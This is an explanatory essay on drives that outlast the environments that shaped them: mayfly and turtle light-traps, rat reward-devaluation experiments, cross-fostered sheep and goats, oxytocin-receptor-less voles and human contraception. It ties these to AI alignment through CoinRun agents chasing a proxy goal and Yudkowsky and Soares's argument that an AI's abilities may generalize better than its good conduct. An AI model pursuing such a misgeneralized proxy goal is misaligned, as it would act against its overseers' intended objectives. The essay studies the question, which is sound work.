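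*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes a bridge over the Danube where two cues misled mayflies. Females fly upstream before laying, which makes up for the distance their eggs and larvae will drift. The bridge's lamps drew them up from the river, and the asphalt below the lamps reflected horizontally polarized light. About 99 per cent of the dead mayflies on the bridge were female. When the researchers placed lights of equal intensity above the river, polarized light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as unpolarized light. When they shone torches at the swarms, hundreds of insects followed the beam, then returned to the lamps once the torch went off. The mayflies could still steer towards light, but doing so no longer led them to a place where their eggs could hatch.

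### Turtles and artificial light

Sea turtle hatchlings usually emerge at night and crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is over the sea, and away from dark shapes such as dunes. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,048 nests on a heavily developed part of the Florida coast. At 377 of them (36 per cent), tracks showed that at least five hatchlings had become disoriented. On average, 54 per cent of the hatchlings from those nests were disoriented. Of the disoriented hatchlings, 39 per cent reached the water and 6 per cent ended up on roads or in car parks.

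These events were more common on nights with less moonlight, when artificial lights stand out more. But the beaches may have differed in other ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of lighting. Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016) tested that effect directly in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, using hatchlings that had already reached the sea. They glued tiny transmitters to 40 green turtles and released half in the dark and half with a lamp shining from a moored boat. On the second night they reversed the order of the conditions and moved the lamp to the other side. With the lamp on, 88 per cent of the tracks headed towards it. The hatchlings also spent 23 per cent longer in the tracking area near the shore, where the risk from predators is greatest.

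### Stronger than anything natural

Asphalt is a supernormal stimulus for mayflies, an object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one does. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen made such stimuli famous in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at a parent's bill, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Some nesting birds preferred a giant model egg to their own.

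These preferences probably have no upper limit because natural conditions never penalized the lack of one. If real eggs vary only a little in size, "sit on the biggest egg" and "sit on the egg most likely to produce a healthy chick" may lead to the same choices. The two rules lead to different choices only when someone offers an egg larger than any bird could lay. The training levels in CoinRun were ambiguous in the same way.

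A cue can also mislead without being exaggerated. Robertson and Hutto imagine a bird that eats insects and chooses a forest by its fresh green leaves. If managers spray part of the forest with insecticide, the leaves there look the same but the insects are gone. The bird is equally likely to settle in either part, which Robertson and Hutto call an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird will prefer the sprayed part. They call this a severe trap because it draws animals away from good habitat.

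Chestnut-collared longspurs, small grassland birds, settled in fields of an introduced plant as readily as in native grassland, but raised fewer young in those fields. Indigo buntings preferred clearings with long, winding forest edges, where they bred less successfully, probably because the edges also attracted predators.

A simple calculation shows why preference matters so much. Suppose that adults in good habitat leave an average of 1.2 surviving offspring each, while those in the trap leave 0.6. If a share p of the population chooses the trap, the average is

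1.2(1 − p) + 0.6p = 1.2 − 0.6p

The population shrinks if this average falls below 1, which happens when more than a third of the animals choose the trap. If half of them do, the average is 0.9. If a severe trap attracts 90 per cent, the average is 0.66, and the population shrinks by about a third each generation.

The danger also depends on how the trap arose. In the mathematical model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, damaging existing habitat was more likely to cause extinction than adding new habitat that was attractive but poor, presumably because damage also reduces the amount of good habitat.

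### The same drive with a different result

In most of these cases, the animals' drives persisted but no longer produced the effects for which selection had favoured them. The mayflies still sought horizontally polarized light, and the hatchlings still headed for the brightest part of their surroundings.

Changing the cue is a good way to test this interpretation. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that mayflies practically ignored a black surface with the texture of a rose petal, which polarizes light only weakly, while many landed on smooth black plastic. Robertson and Blumstein describe a remedy for bridges that uses the insects' attraction to light. Lamps at the base of the bridge keep them near the water, where they lay their eggs successfully. Their instincts don't have to change, because following the cue benefits them again.

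The mayfly's drive is better described as "lay eggs on whatever polarizes light horizontally" than as "lay eggs on water" with a failure on roads, because the first description also predicts the mayfly's choices between plastic, cloth and foil. Some other water insects check a surface again after landing and soon leave if it is unsuitable. Kriska and colleagues saw no sign of this in the six mayfly species they watched. They suggest that the visual signal was strong enough to override the other senses.

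### Learning to avoid a trap

Almost all animals can learn, but many traps prevent them from learning to correct such mistakes. To do so, according to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, an animal must perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then adjust its behaviour. The mayflies on the Danube bridge die soon after laying, and a hatchling that crawls onto a road may not get another chance. A frog may leave a pond after laying her eggs and never find out that it dried up too early for the tadpoles.

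Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but poor food for their chicks. Learning helped create this trap, and to escape it the birds would have to learn to avoid something that keeps rewarding them. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* raises a similar concern about animals that return to places where breeding went well and leave those where it went badly. This rule is sensible if last year's success predicts this year's, but rapid change can make it unreliable.

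Animals learn better when they can survive their mistakes and the results are quick and obvious. Some primates, for example, have learned to disarm hunters' snares. Other animals don't need to learn because their old responses happen to suit the new situation. Australian bush rats react more defensively to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they already know.

### Evolving out of a trap

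Selection can also free a population from a trap if some of its members already resist the lure and pass this resistance on. In the calculation above, an animal in good habitat leaves twice as many offspring as one in the trap. Suppose that only 1 animal in a population of 1,000 resists the lure and that offspring behave like their parents. The ratio of resistant to susceptible animals then doubles each generation, so after about ten generations half the population is resistant, but only about 12 animals are left. If 100 of the original 1,000 had been resistant, the population would have fallen to about 320 before recovering.

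This illustrates the warning by Schlaepfer and colleagues that a population may fall below the minimum it needs to survive before it has adapted. But the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* suggests that rapid evolution could save many populations. How quickly a population adapts also depends on how its animals acquire their preferences. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolution experiment, argues that traps are most stable when the preference is directly inherited. If animals instead prefer the kind of place where they grew up, a few that settle in the better habitat by mistake will produce offspring that choose it, so the preference can shift without genetic change. Neither the model nor the experiment can show how many years a wild population would need to adapt.

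Some traps may last because they catch too few animals to exert much selection. Kriska and colleagues point out that natural tar pits in California and Ukraine trapped water insects during the last ice ages, probably also through polarized light, yet mayflies still respond to it. Robertson and Hutto observe that a trap that covers a small area compared with good habitat puts little selection pressure on the whole population. If nearly every surface that polarizes light strongly is water, insects that ignore the cue will probably do worse than insects that follow it, even if some of those that follow it die in tar.

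When a population does evolve out of a trap, the old drive weakens or disappears, and the animals' behavior suits their habitat better. This resembles retraining the CoinRun agent on levels with scattered coins, though many animals die or lose their offspring in the process.

### Which cases enter the record

The number of known evolutionary traps, in which an instinct misleads an animal in an altered habitat, can't show how often instincts fail. Biologists and journalists are more likely to notice a beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle than a beetle that finds a mate. National Geographic (2013), for example, introduced evolutionary traps to its readers with a tree frog that had tried to eat a Christmas light. Nobody keeps a comparable list of old instincts that still work in cities and on farms.

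Many reported traps also lack good evidence. To count as a trap, a habitat must attract animals at least as strongly as the alternatives do, and they must survive or breed less well there. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that others had cited as doing so, and only five met these standards. Eighteen treated high density as a sign of preference, although animals may crowd into a poor habitat because stronger rivals keep them out of a better one. The mayfly experiments were among the three strongest cases. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* estimates that studies across ecology and evolutionary biology overstate effects about fourfold.

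There is also an opposite bias, because no one can report a trap that destroyed a population before anyone studied it. Robertson and Blumstein know of one trap that wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly and another that eliminated one of the last two populations of an endangered lizard. Researchers could identify the cause because they were already watching these populations. Most of the evidence that traps make populations collapse comes from simulations.

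About half of the species with well-documented traps are endangered, a higher proportion than among birds, mammals, amphibians or reptiles in general. Traps may have made these species rare, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that scientists may find more traps in rare species because they study them more closely. Even for sea turtles, which are well studied, the long-term effect on population size is uncertain. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that turtles can take decades to mature, so hatchling deaths on lit beaches may not reduce the number of adults until long afterwards.

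## Rats whose rewards change in value

Psychologists have studied what rats do when their surroundings stay the same but they no longer want the reward they work for. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or only because pressing at the sight of the lever was rewarded before. An observer can't tell which while the rat still wants the food. In a devaluation test, experimenters make the food unwanted and then check whether the rat stops pressing, without giving it any new feedback.

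### Making the food unwanted

The test became standard after Adams and Dickinson (1981) used it in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It had three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food.
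3. The rats returned to the lever, but pressing no longer produced anything.

The experimenters created the aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. In the test, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the control rats did. The control rats had about as strong an aversion to another food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Learning during the test can't explain it either, because the lever delivered no food and the rats couldn't discover that pressing now led to something nasty. The evidence is the difference between the groups rather than the decline in pressing, since rats in both groups would gradually stop pressing an unrewarded lever.

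The rats that pressed less were goal-directed, which means their pressing depended on which food they expected and how much they currently wanted it. A habitual rat keeps pressing for food it would no longer eat, because the lever and the cage alone prompt it to press.

Long training can turn goal-directed pressing into a habit. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After the food became unwanted, the first group pressed less, but the second group pressed as much as rats that still wanted the food. But rats that can choose between two responses during training may stay goal-directed even after long training, possibly because choosing gives them a reason to keep track of what each response brings.

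Habitual rats do learn to dislike the food. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats ate far fewer sugar pellets after the pellets had made them ill. Yet in a test without food, they pressed the lever as much as rats that had stayed healthy. They pressed less than the healthy rats when the lever delivered pellets again, so their habit weakened once they experienced the consequences.

### Stored and computed values

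Researchers in reinforcement learning often describe habits as model-free and goal-directed actions as model-based. A model-free learner stores a number Q for each action and adjusts it after each result:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and α is the learning rate. The learner doesn't record what the reward was, only how good it was. A model-based learner remembers which outcomes each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

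value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × current value of outcome

Suppose a lever always delivers one pellet worth 10, and the rat could instead groom itself, which is worth 2. After long training, both kinds of learner value pressing at 10. Illness then reduces the value of the pellet to 0. The model-based learner multiplies a probability of 1 by a value of 0, gets 0, and grooms. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 10, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the illness, so it presses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unrewarded press lowers the stored value to 9 and the second to 8.1. It takes 16 such presses to bring it below 2, the value of grooming.

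Stored values are quick and easy to use, and they give the right answer as long as circumstances stay the same. During training, the rat's behaviour doesn't show which method it uses, just as an agent's behaviour in the original CoinRun levels didn't show whether it was after the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

### Tasting the food again

Even a goal-directed rat may rely on an out-of-date value. In the early 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar solution, then made them ill once. Only rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed the lever less. The others had apparently formed an aversion to the solution but had not yet discovered that they disliked it. Balleine and colleagues call this discovery incentive learning.

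In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla questioned whether rats need this second taste. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness. The rats performed the corresponding action less, although they had not tasted the reward again.

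Balleine and colleagues suggest that how a drop in a reward's value affects an action depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half received an injection that made them ill immediately after the sugar. The other half received it six hours later, too late to form the same aversion. When tested the next day without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second.

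### A sudden appetite for salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a more dramatic change. Robinson and Berridge taught 12 rats that when a metal lever appeared and a sound played, a tube would squirt a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. Over at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, they learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

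The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

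A value stored from past rewards can't explain this, because every earlier experience with the lever had ended in disgust and the stored value would have been negative. The rats also hadn't tasted the solution in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. They must have combined their memory that the lever meant saltiness with the current state of their bodies.

The reverse change supports this explanation. Later on the test day, the rats received the solution again and showed signs of enjoying it. Five days of free access to salt then restored their normal salt balance. When the lever reappeared, they partly went back to avoiding it, although their last taste of the solution had been pleasant.

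Robinson and Berridge describe the effect with a formula that can be written as

V = r + log κ + γV_next

V is the cue's current pull, r is its learned value, and κ represents the animal's bodily state. The last term adds the value of what comes next, reduced by a discount factor γ. In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2, nothing further is expected, and salt deficiency raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm adds about 4.6 and V becomes 2.6. Because the bodily state adds to the learned value instead of multiplying it, it can turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one. The formula alone doesn't explain why the sugar lever did not become more attractive, because that also depends on the rat remembering which taste each lever predicts.

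The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. Salt deficiency was also new to these rats but common among wild animals, so natural selection could have prepared rats for it, whereas it had not prepared mayflies for asphalt roads.

### Why thirsty rats did not do the same

Other rats have failed a test that looks very similar. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty instead. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk the sugar solution while thirsty.

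Byrnes suggests that the difference lies in how soon the rat expects the reward. He proposes that inborn circuits respond to predictions of immediate bodily events, such as a salty taste, depending on what the body needs, and that these predictions fade quickly when a delay or another step comes first. The salt lever came out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap, so they relied on a value learned from experience. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats trained while hungry and tested when full still pressed the lever often but seldom went through the flap to the food. This fits the explanation well, although the smell of food near the flap might also have mattered.

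These results complicate the division between model-free and model-based learning, which Byrnes doubts is a helpful way to describe the brain. A rat can predict an outcome and still use an old value for it. The table shows what each method would lead a rat to do in a test without food, after illness has made the food unwanted.

| Basis of the behaviour | Before tasting the food again | After tasting the food again |
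|---|---|---|
| Stored value of the action | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Predicted food, with a remembered value | Keeps pressing | Presses less |
| Predicted food, valued by the current bodily state | Presses less | Presses less |

A test before the second taste therefore can't distinguish a habit from an expectation that still carries the reward's old value, because the rat behaves the same way in both cases until it has had a chance to update that value.

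The salt experiment also shows why constant behaviour is a poor sign of a stable goal. The rats went from avoiding the lever to seeking it, but a single drive, "keep the body's salt in balance", describes both responses. That drive persisted, and it still matched the effect for which selection had favoured it. The rats with 500 rewarded presses kept pressing as before, though this would have earned them food they no longer wanted. An observer who watched only the levers would have wrongly concluded that the salt rats' goal had changed and that the other rats' goal had not.

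### The search for habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that long training produces habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five experiments, involving 304 people in all, that failed to find such an effect. In one, participants pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Participants responded 74 per cent less to the signal for the disconnected side and only 2 per cent less to the other. These reductions didn't differ significantly between participants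 who had practised 33 times with each signal and those who had practised twice.

Two of the experiments closely followed Tricomi's method. In one, the group with one day of training made an average of 1,897 presses and the group with three days made 8,642, but both groups reacted similarly after eating their fill of a snack. In both experiments, the data favoured, by a factor of nearly four, a model in which the length of training made no difference to this reaction.

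Two later teams also found no effect of longer training with this method. But most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, so the teams concluded that even one day of training had been enough to create habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue for a simpler explanation, that people who are full may still want a snack for later, so pressing for it can be goal-directed.

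They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, then told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour, and most of the others adjusted to some extent. Students trained for three days were more likely to adjust clearly than those trained for one (40 of 52, compared with 31 of 55), the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. People who still liked the devalued item tended to change their behaviour less, and the researchers found the same when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so continued liking may not explain every failure to adjust. Still, an experimenter who doesn't check that each person has stopped wanting the reward can mistake a goal for a habit in a devaluation test.

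In the other standard test for habits, responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test also failed to reveal habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

Methods that depart further from the original animal experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on people's own phones and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had received more training and more rewards. People who relied more on model-free learning were also more goal-directed, contrary to the usual link between model-free learning and habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced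 inflexible responses in a session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another.

Time pressure may be the clearest way to bring out a habit. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which of four responses went with each of four pictures, in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. People with more practice mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to respond. The habit remained in people who knew the new rule and could follow it, and a test without a time limit would not have revealed it.

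## Sheep raised by goats, and voles without a bonding receptor

A single illness can make a rat stop wanting a food it used to work for, but attachments to other animals can be much harder to change. Researchers have tested how durable these attachments are by having goats raise lambs and sheep raise kids, and by breeding voles without a receptor that seemed essential for forming pairs.

### Lambs with goat mothers

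Many newly hatched birds follow the first conspicuous thing they see, usually a parent but sometimes a person or an object. As adults, they are sexually attracted to whatever resembles it. This is called imprinting. *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals* defines it as the rapid learning of a clear and stable preference during a sensitive period, a limited stage of early life. The neuroscientist Keith Kendrick recalls that many scientists doubted that anything so inflexible occurred in mammals (Kendrick, 2002, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*).

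Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues tested this in *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998) with sheep and goats, whose mothers form strong bonds with individual offspring. Goats fostered 21 newborn lambs and sheep fostered 18 newborn kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The animals grew up in mixed groups, where they could always meet adults and young of their own species. Some had a sibling of their own species, and others had one of their foster mother's species. A comparison group of lambs and kids grew up in the same surroundings with mothers of their own species.

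Once the animals were sexually mature, the researchers gave them daily choices between tethered male and female sheep and goats. Males almost always chose to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species, though they sometimes mated with their own, especially when they had no alternative. The effect on females was weaker, and Kendrick reports that they eventually chose the two species about equally. The comparison animals chose only their own species. Photographs of faces produced the same preferences as live animals, which suggests that the animals relied heavily on sight.

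The mother seems to have mattered more than other company. The comparison animals had also known both species from birth, and the species of a fostered animal's sibling made no difference. The evidence about siblings is weaker, because dividing the 39 fostered animals by species, sex and type of sibling leaves only about five in each group.

Fostering also left much of the animals' behaviour unchanged. Lambs with goat mothers played and groomed themselves more than other lambs, as goats do, but they still sounded like sheep and didn't take up climbing or browsing on shrubs.

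In nature, a male makes the same choices whether he prefers females that look like his mother or females of his own species. Fostering by the other species made these preferences lead to different choices, and the males chose females that looked like their foster mothers. A ram that pursues goats will leave few or no offspring, so his drive no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it.

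### Years among their own kind

The researchers then moved the fostered animals into flocks of only their own species and tested them again each year. The fuller report, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), gives the length of this period as three years, although Kendrick's later account gives four. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one to two years the females were mating only with their own species, but kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

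The males had no chance in these flocks to pursue their old preference and find it unrewarding. Maze agents similarly kept preferences from a first stage of training when the second stage left out the old goal. But that lack of opportunity can't fully explain why the males' preference persisted, because the females' preference changed in the same conditions.

The researchers found no sign that foster mothers treated sons and daughters differently. Males castrated within two days of birth, then given a short course of testosterone as adults, had the same mating preferences as uncastrated males. The males' stronger attachment therefore didn't depend on their own testosterone as they grew up, and the researchers suggest that sex hormones had shaped their brains before birth or very soon after. The difference between the sexes may not be the same in other mammals. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting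 and speciation in deer mice* describes fostering experiments in which only the males of one species of mouse imprinted on their parents, while in a closely related species fostering easily changed the animals' preferences.

An older experiment had a very different result. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took male lambs and kids from their mothers before they had suckled. They raised 15 lambs and 15 kids in mixed pairs, each out of sight of the other pairs, and 12 more of each species in same-species pairs. At about eight months, each animal spent a day in a pasture with six rams at one end and six male goats at the other. Lambs raised with a kid spent much more time beside the goats than other lambs did, and kids raised with a lamb spent more time beside the sheep than other kids did.

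The animals then lived in one mixed group for five weeks and spent the next 34 to 90 days with only their own species. When Price and Tomlinson repeated the test, animals from mixed pairs no longer differed significantly from those raised with their own kind. They concluded that 60 to 90 days was enough to reverse the preference.

The obvious difference is that these animals had imprinted, if at all, on a companion of their own age, while Kendrick's had a foster mother. The lambs and kids in mixed pairs had seen almost nobody else for months, so the amount of early contact can't explain why the preference lasted in Kendrick's males. But Price and Tomlinson also measured which herd of males a male preferred to stand beside, whereas Kendrick's team measured males' interest in females. Preferences for male company may be easier to change. An experiment that used the same test for animals raised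 by foster mothers and animals raised with companions could show which difference matters.

Kendrick and colleagues wrote that the bond with a mother "may irreversibly determine" a male's preferences. The males' preferences didn't change in three years, which is strong evidence that early experience can fix what a drive is directed at, despite long exposure to something else. It doesn't show that the preferences were irreversible, since nobody tried to train the males out of them. The experiment also can't show when the sensitive period ends, because all the fostering began at birth.

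### A receptor that seemed essential

Prairie voles are small North American rodents and among the few mammals that form lasting pairs. Both parents care for the young and reject other potential mates. Researchers measure the bond with a partner preference test. They tether a vole's partner at one end of an enclosure and a stranger of the opposite sex at the other, then record how long the vole huddles with each.

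For decades the evidence suggested that this bond depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. It attaches to receptors, proteins that pass its signal on to cells. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts that infusing oxytocin into the brains of female voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, unless a drug blocked the receptor. Prairie voles also have many more of these receptors than promiscuous voles do in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Using a virus to reduce the receptors there impaired pair bonding.

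Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, edited the receptor's gene in single-cell embryos and bred three lines of voles without the receptor, each line with a different mutation. A radioactive molecule that normally attaches to the receptor did not attach in these animals' brains. Each vole lived for seven days with a normal vole of the opposite sex before taking the partner preference test.

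The researchers tested 106 voles without the receptor and 106 normal ones. In all three lines, both males and females without the receptor huddled longer with their partner than with the stranger, much as normal voles did. They also generally attacked strangers more than partners, though the difference was not significant in the males of one line, a group of only eight. The results agreed across three mutations, two enclosure designs and three laboratories, so a faulty mutation or an odd test is unlikely to have produced them.

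Even nursing partly survived the loss of the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin triggers the release of milk, and mice that lack the receptor lose all their pups within a day of birth. Vole mothers that lacked it still raised many pups to weaning, although fewer survived than normal and the survivors weighed less.

The drive to stay with a partner can therefore develop without a receptor that the drug studies had suggested was essential. This doesn't show that an existing attachment would survive losing the receptor, because these voles never had it.

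### What the missing receptor changes

Later experiments found effects that the first test had missed. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as voles met, mated and chose between partners and strangers. When females without the receptor first met a male, they interacted with him less than normal females did. Males without the receptor interacted more with a new female than normal males did, and none of them struck her.

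Females usually form bonds faster than males, so the researchers tested them only six hours after the introduction. Females without the receptor already preferred their partner as clearly as normal females did, and they entered the stranger's chamber less often.

After five days with a partner, all ten normal males preferred her to a stranger. Of nine males without the receptor, five clearly preferred the partner and three clearly preferred the stranger. Within half an hour of meeting their partner, the males that later preferred the stranger were already spending more time beside the partner and less time sniffing her than the other males were. Long and colleagues warn that the groups were small, but the 2023 study compared group averages, which could have hidden a minority of males that preferred the stranger.

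The missing receptor more clearly impaired friendships, the lasting bonds that prairie voles form with companions of their own sex. Annaliese Beery and colleagues studied these bonds in 2025. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, voles without the receptor made friends more slowly and lost interest in them when other voles joined the group. They also pressed a lever about as often to reach a stranger as their companion. Normal voles stayed with their friends more reliably.

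Devanand Manoli, who worked on all these studies, suggests that bonding has two parts, becoming attached to one animal and rejecting others, and that the receptor matters more for rejection. This fits the friendship results and the three males that preferred a stranger, but it fits the females in the 2026 study poorly, because they avoided strangers more than normal females did. The receptor's role seems to vary with sex and the kind of relationship.

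### Redundancy and compensation

If voles can form pairs without the receptor, it is puzzling that blocking it in normal voles stops them from doing so. Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may also block something else. The receptors for vasopressin, a close relative of oxytocin, are a likely target, because the two hormones differ in only two of their nine amino acids and each can attach to the other's receptors. However, the virus that reduced the number of oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens also impaired bonding, and it worked quite differently from the drugs.

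Another possibility is redundancy, which can make a drive very persistent because two or more pathways can each do the same job. If two pathways can each sustain bonding, and each fails independently in 1 animal in 100, both will fail in only 1 in 10,000. Vasopressin receptors are the obvious candidate for a second pathway. If a backup were always ready, blocking the oxytocin receptor alone should do little harm. But *The Oxytocin–Vasopressin Pathway in the Context of Love and Fear* reports that blocking either type of receptor was enough to disrupt pair bonding. Redundancy can therefore explain the older results only if the drugs were also unselective.

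Developmental compensation avoids this difficulty. On this account, the brain normally relies on the oxytocin receptor, but if the receptor is missing from the start, other pathways take over as the brain grows. An adult brain that suddenly loses the receptor has no time to adjust. Berendzen and Manoli (2022), in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, describe a parallel in zebrafish. Reducing the activity of certain genes causes severe defects in the fish's blood vessels, yet fish that lack one of these genes entirely look normal because other genes become more active. Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same result despite disturbances. Berendzen and Manoli suggest that natural selection may have canalized pair bonding in prairie voles because bonding was so important to them.

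Nobody has found what substitutes for the missing receptor in voles. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, and no change in vasopressin receptors in the few animals they checked. Beery's team found that voles without the receptor released less oxytocin than normal in the nucleus accumbens. Extra oxytocin is therefore an unlikely substitute, although the remaining oxytocin might still act through vasopressin receptors.

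Long and colleagues suggest that the drug and gene-editing results may differ because the receptor speeds up bonding but isn't strictly necessary for it. An earlier study found that voles without the receptor were slower to prefer their partners. But the females in the 2026 study showed no such delay at six hours, so the receptor's effect on speed can explain at most part of the difference.

Two experiments could help distinguish between the other explanations. Researchers could remove the receptor from voles that grew up with it, or give the blocking drug to voles that never had the receptor. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, though more than one could be true.

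| Explanation | Voles that lose the receptor as adults | Voles born without the receptor, given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The drug also blocks something else that bonding needs | Form bonds | Fail to form bonds |
| Another pathway always does the same job | Form bonds | Form bonds |
| Other pathways take over during development | Struggle to form bonds | Form bonds |

The virus experiment comes close to the first of these tests, and its result favours compensation. But it reduced the receptors in only one region, which might disturb a network of brain regions more than losing them everywhere would. Berendzen and colleagues also propose breeding voles that lack the vasopressin receptor, or both receptors. If voles could bond when either receptor was missing, but not when both were, each receptor must be able to compensate for the loss of the other. That would identify the backup, but it wouldn't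 show whether the backup had been available all along or had taken over during development.

The answer would show which kinds of damage the drive can withstand. If a backup is always in place, an adult vole could suddenly lose the receptor and still form a bond. If the brain has to build a substitute as it grows, an adult that suddenly lost the receptor could be unable to bond, even though a vole born without it would still bond.

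## Human reproduction after contraception

Desire for a mate and care for the young helped human ancestors leave descendants. But contraception now lets people have sex for decades without having a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, see this as a leading example of minds that pursue something other than what selection favoured.

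### The argument from contraception

The argument concerns inclusive fitness, an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. Helping a sister raise two extra children therefore counts as much as having one child.

According to Soares in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive fitness, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They had no concept of fitness, so they couldn't have been pursuing it. Humans can understand fitness, but they kept their old motives. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of its benefits.

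In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that the link between human drives and fitness survived the introduction of farming, about 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. It broke later, when people invented contraception and many other things too quickly for natural selection to respond. People therefore caused this distribution shift themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a warning that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good conduct does.

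*A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives everyday evidence that most people don't try to have as many children as possible. People compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and in the most industrialized regions from roughly three or four to two or fewer.

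A man who cared only about genetic fitness would at least try to donate to a sperm bank, and few men do. This is weaker evidence than it seems that men have other goals, because demand for donors is limited and most men couldn't have hundreds of children this way.

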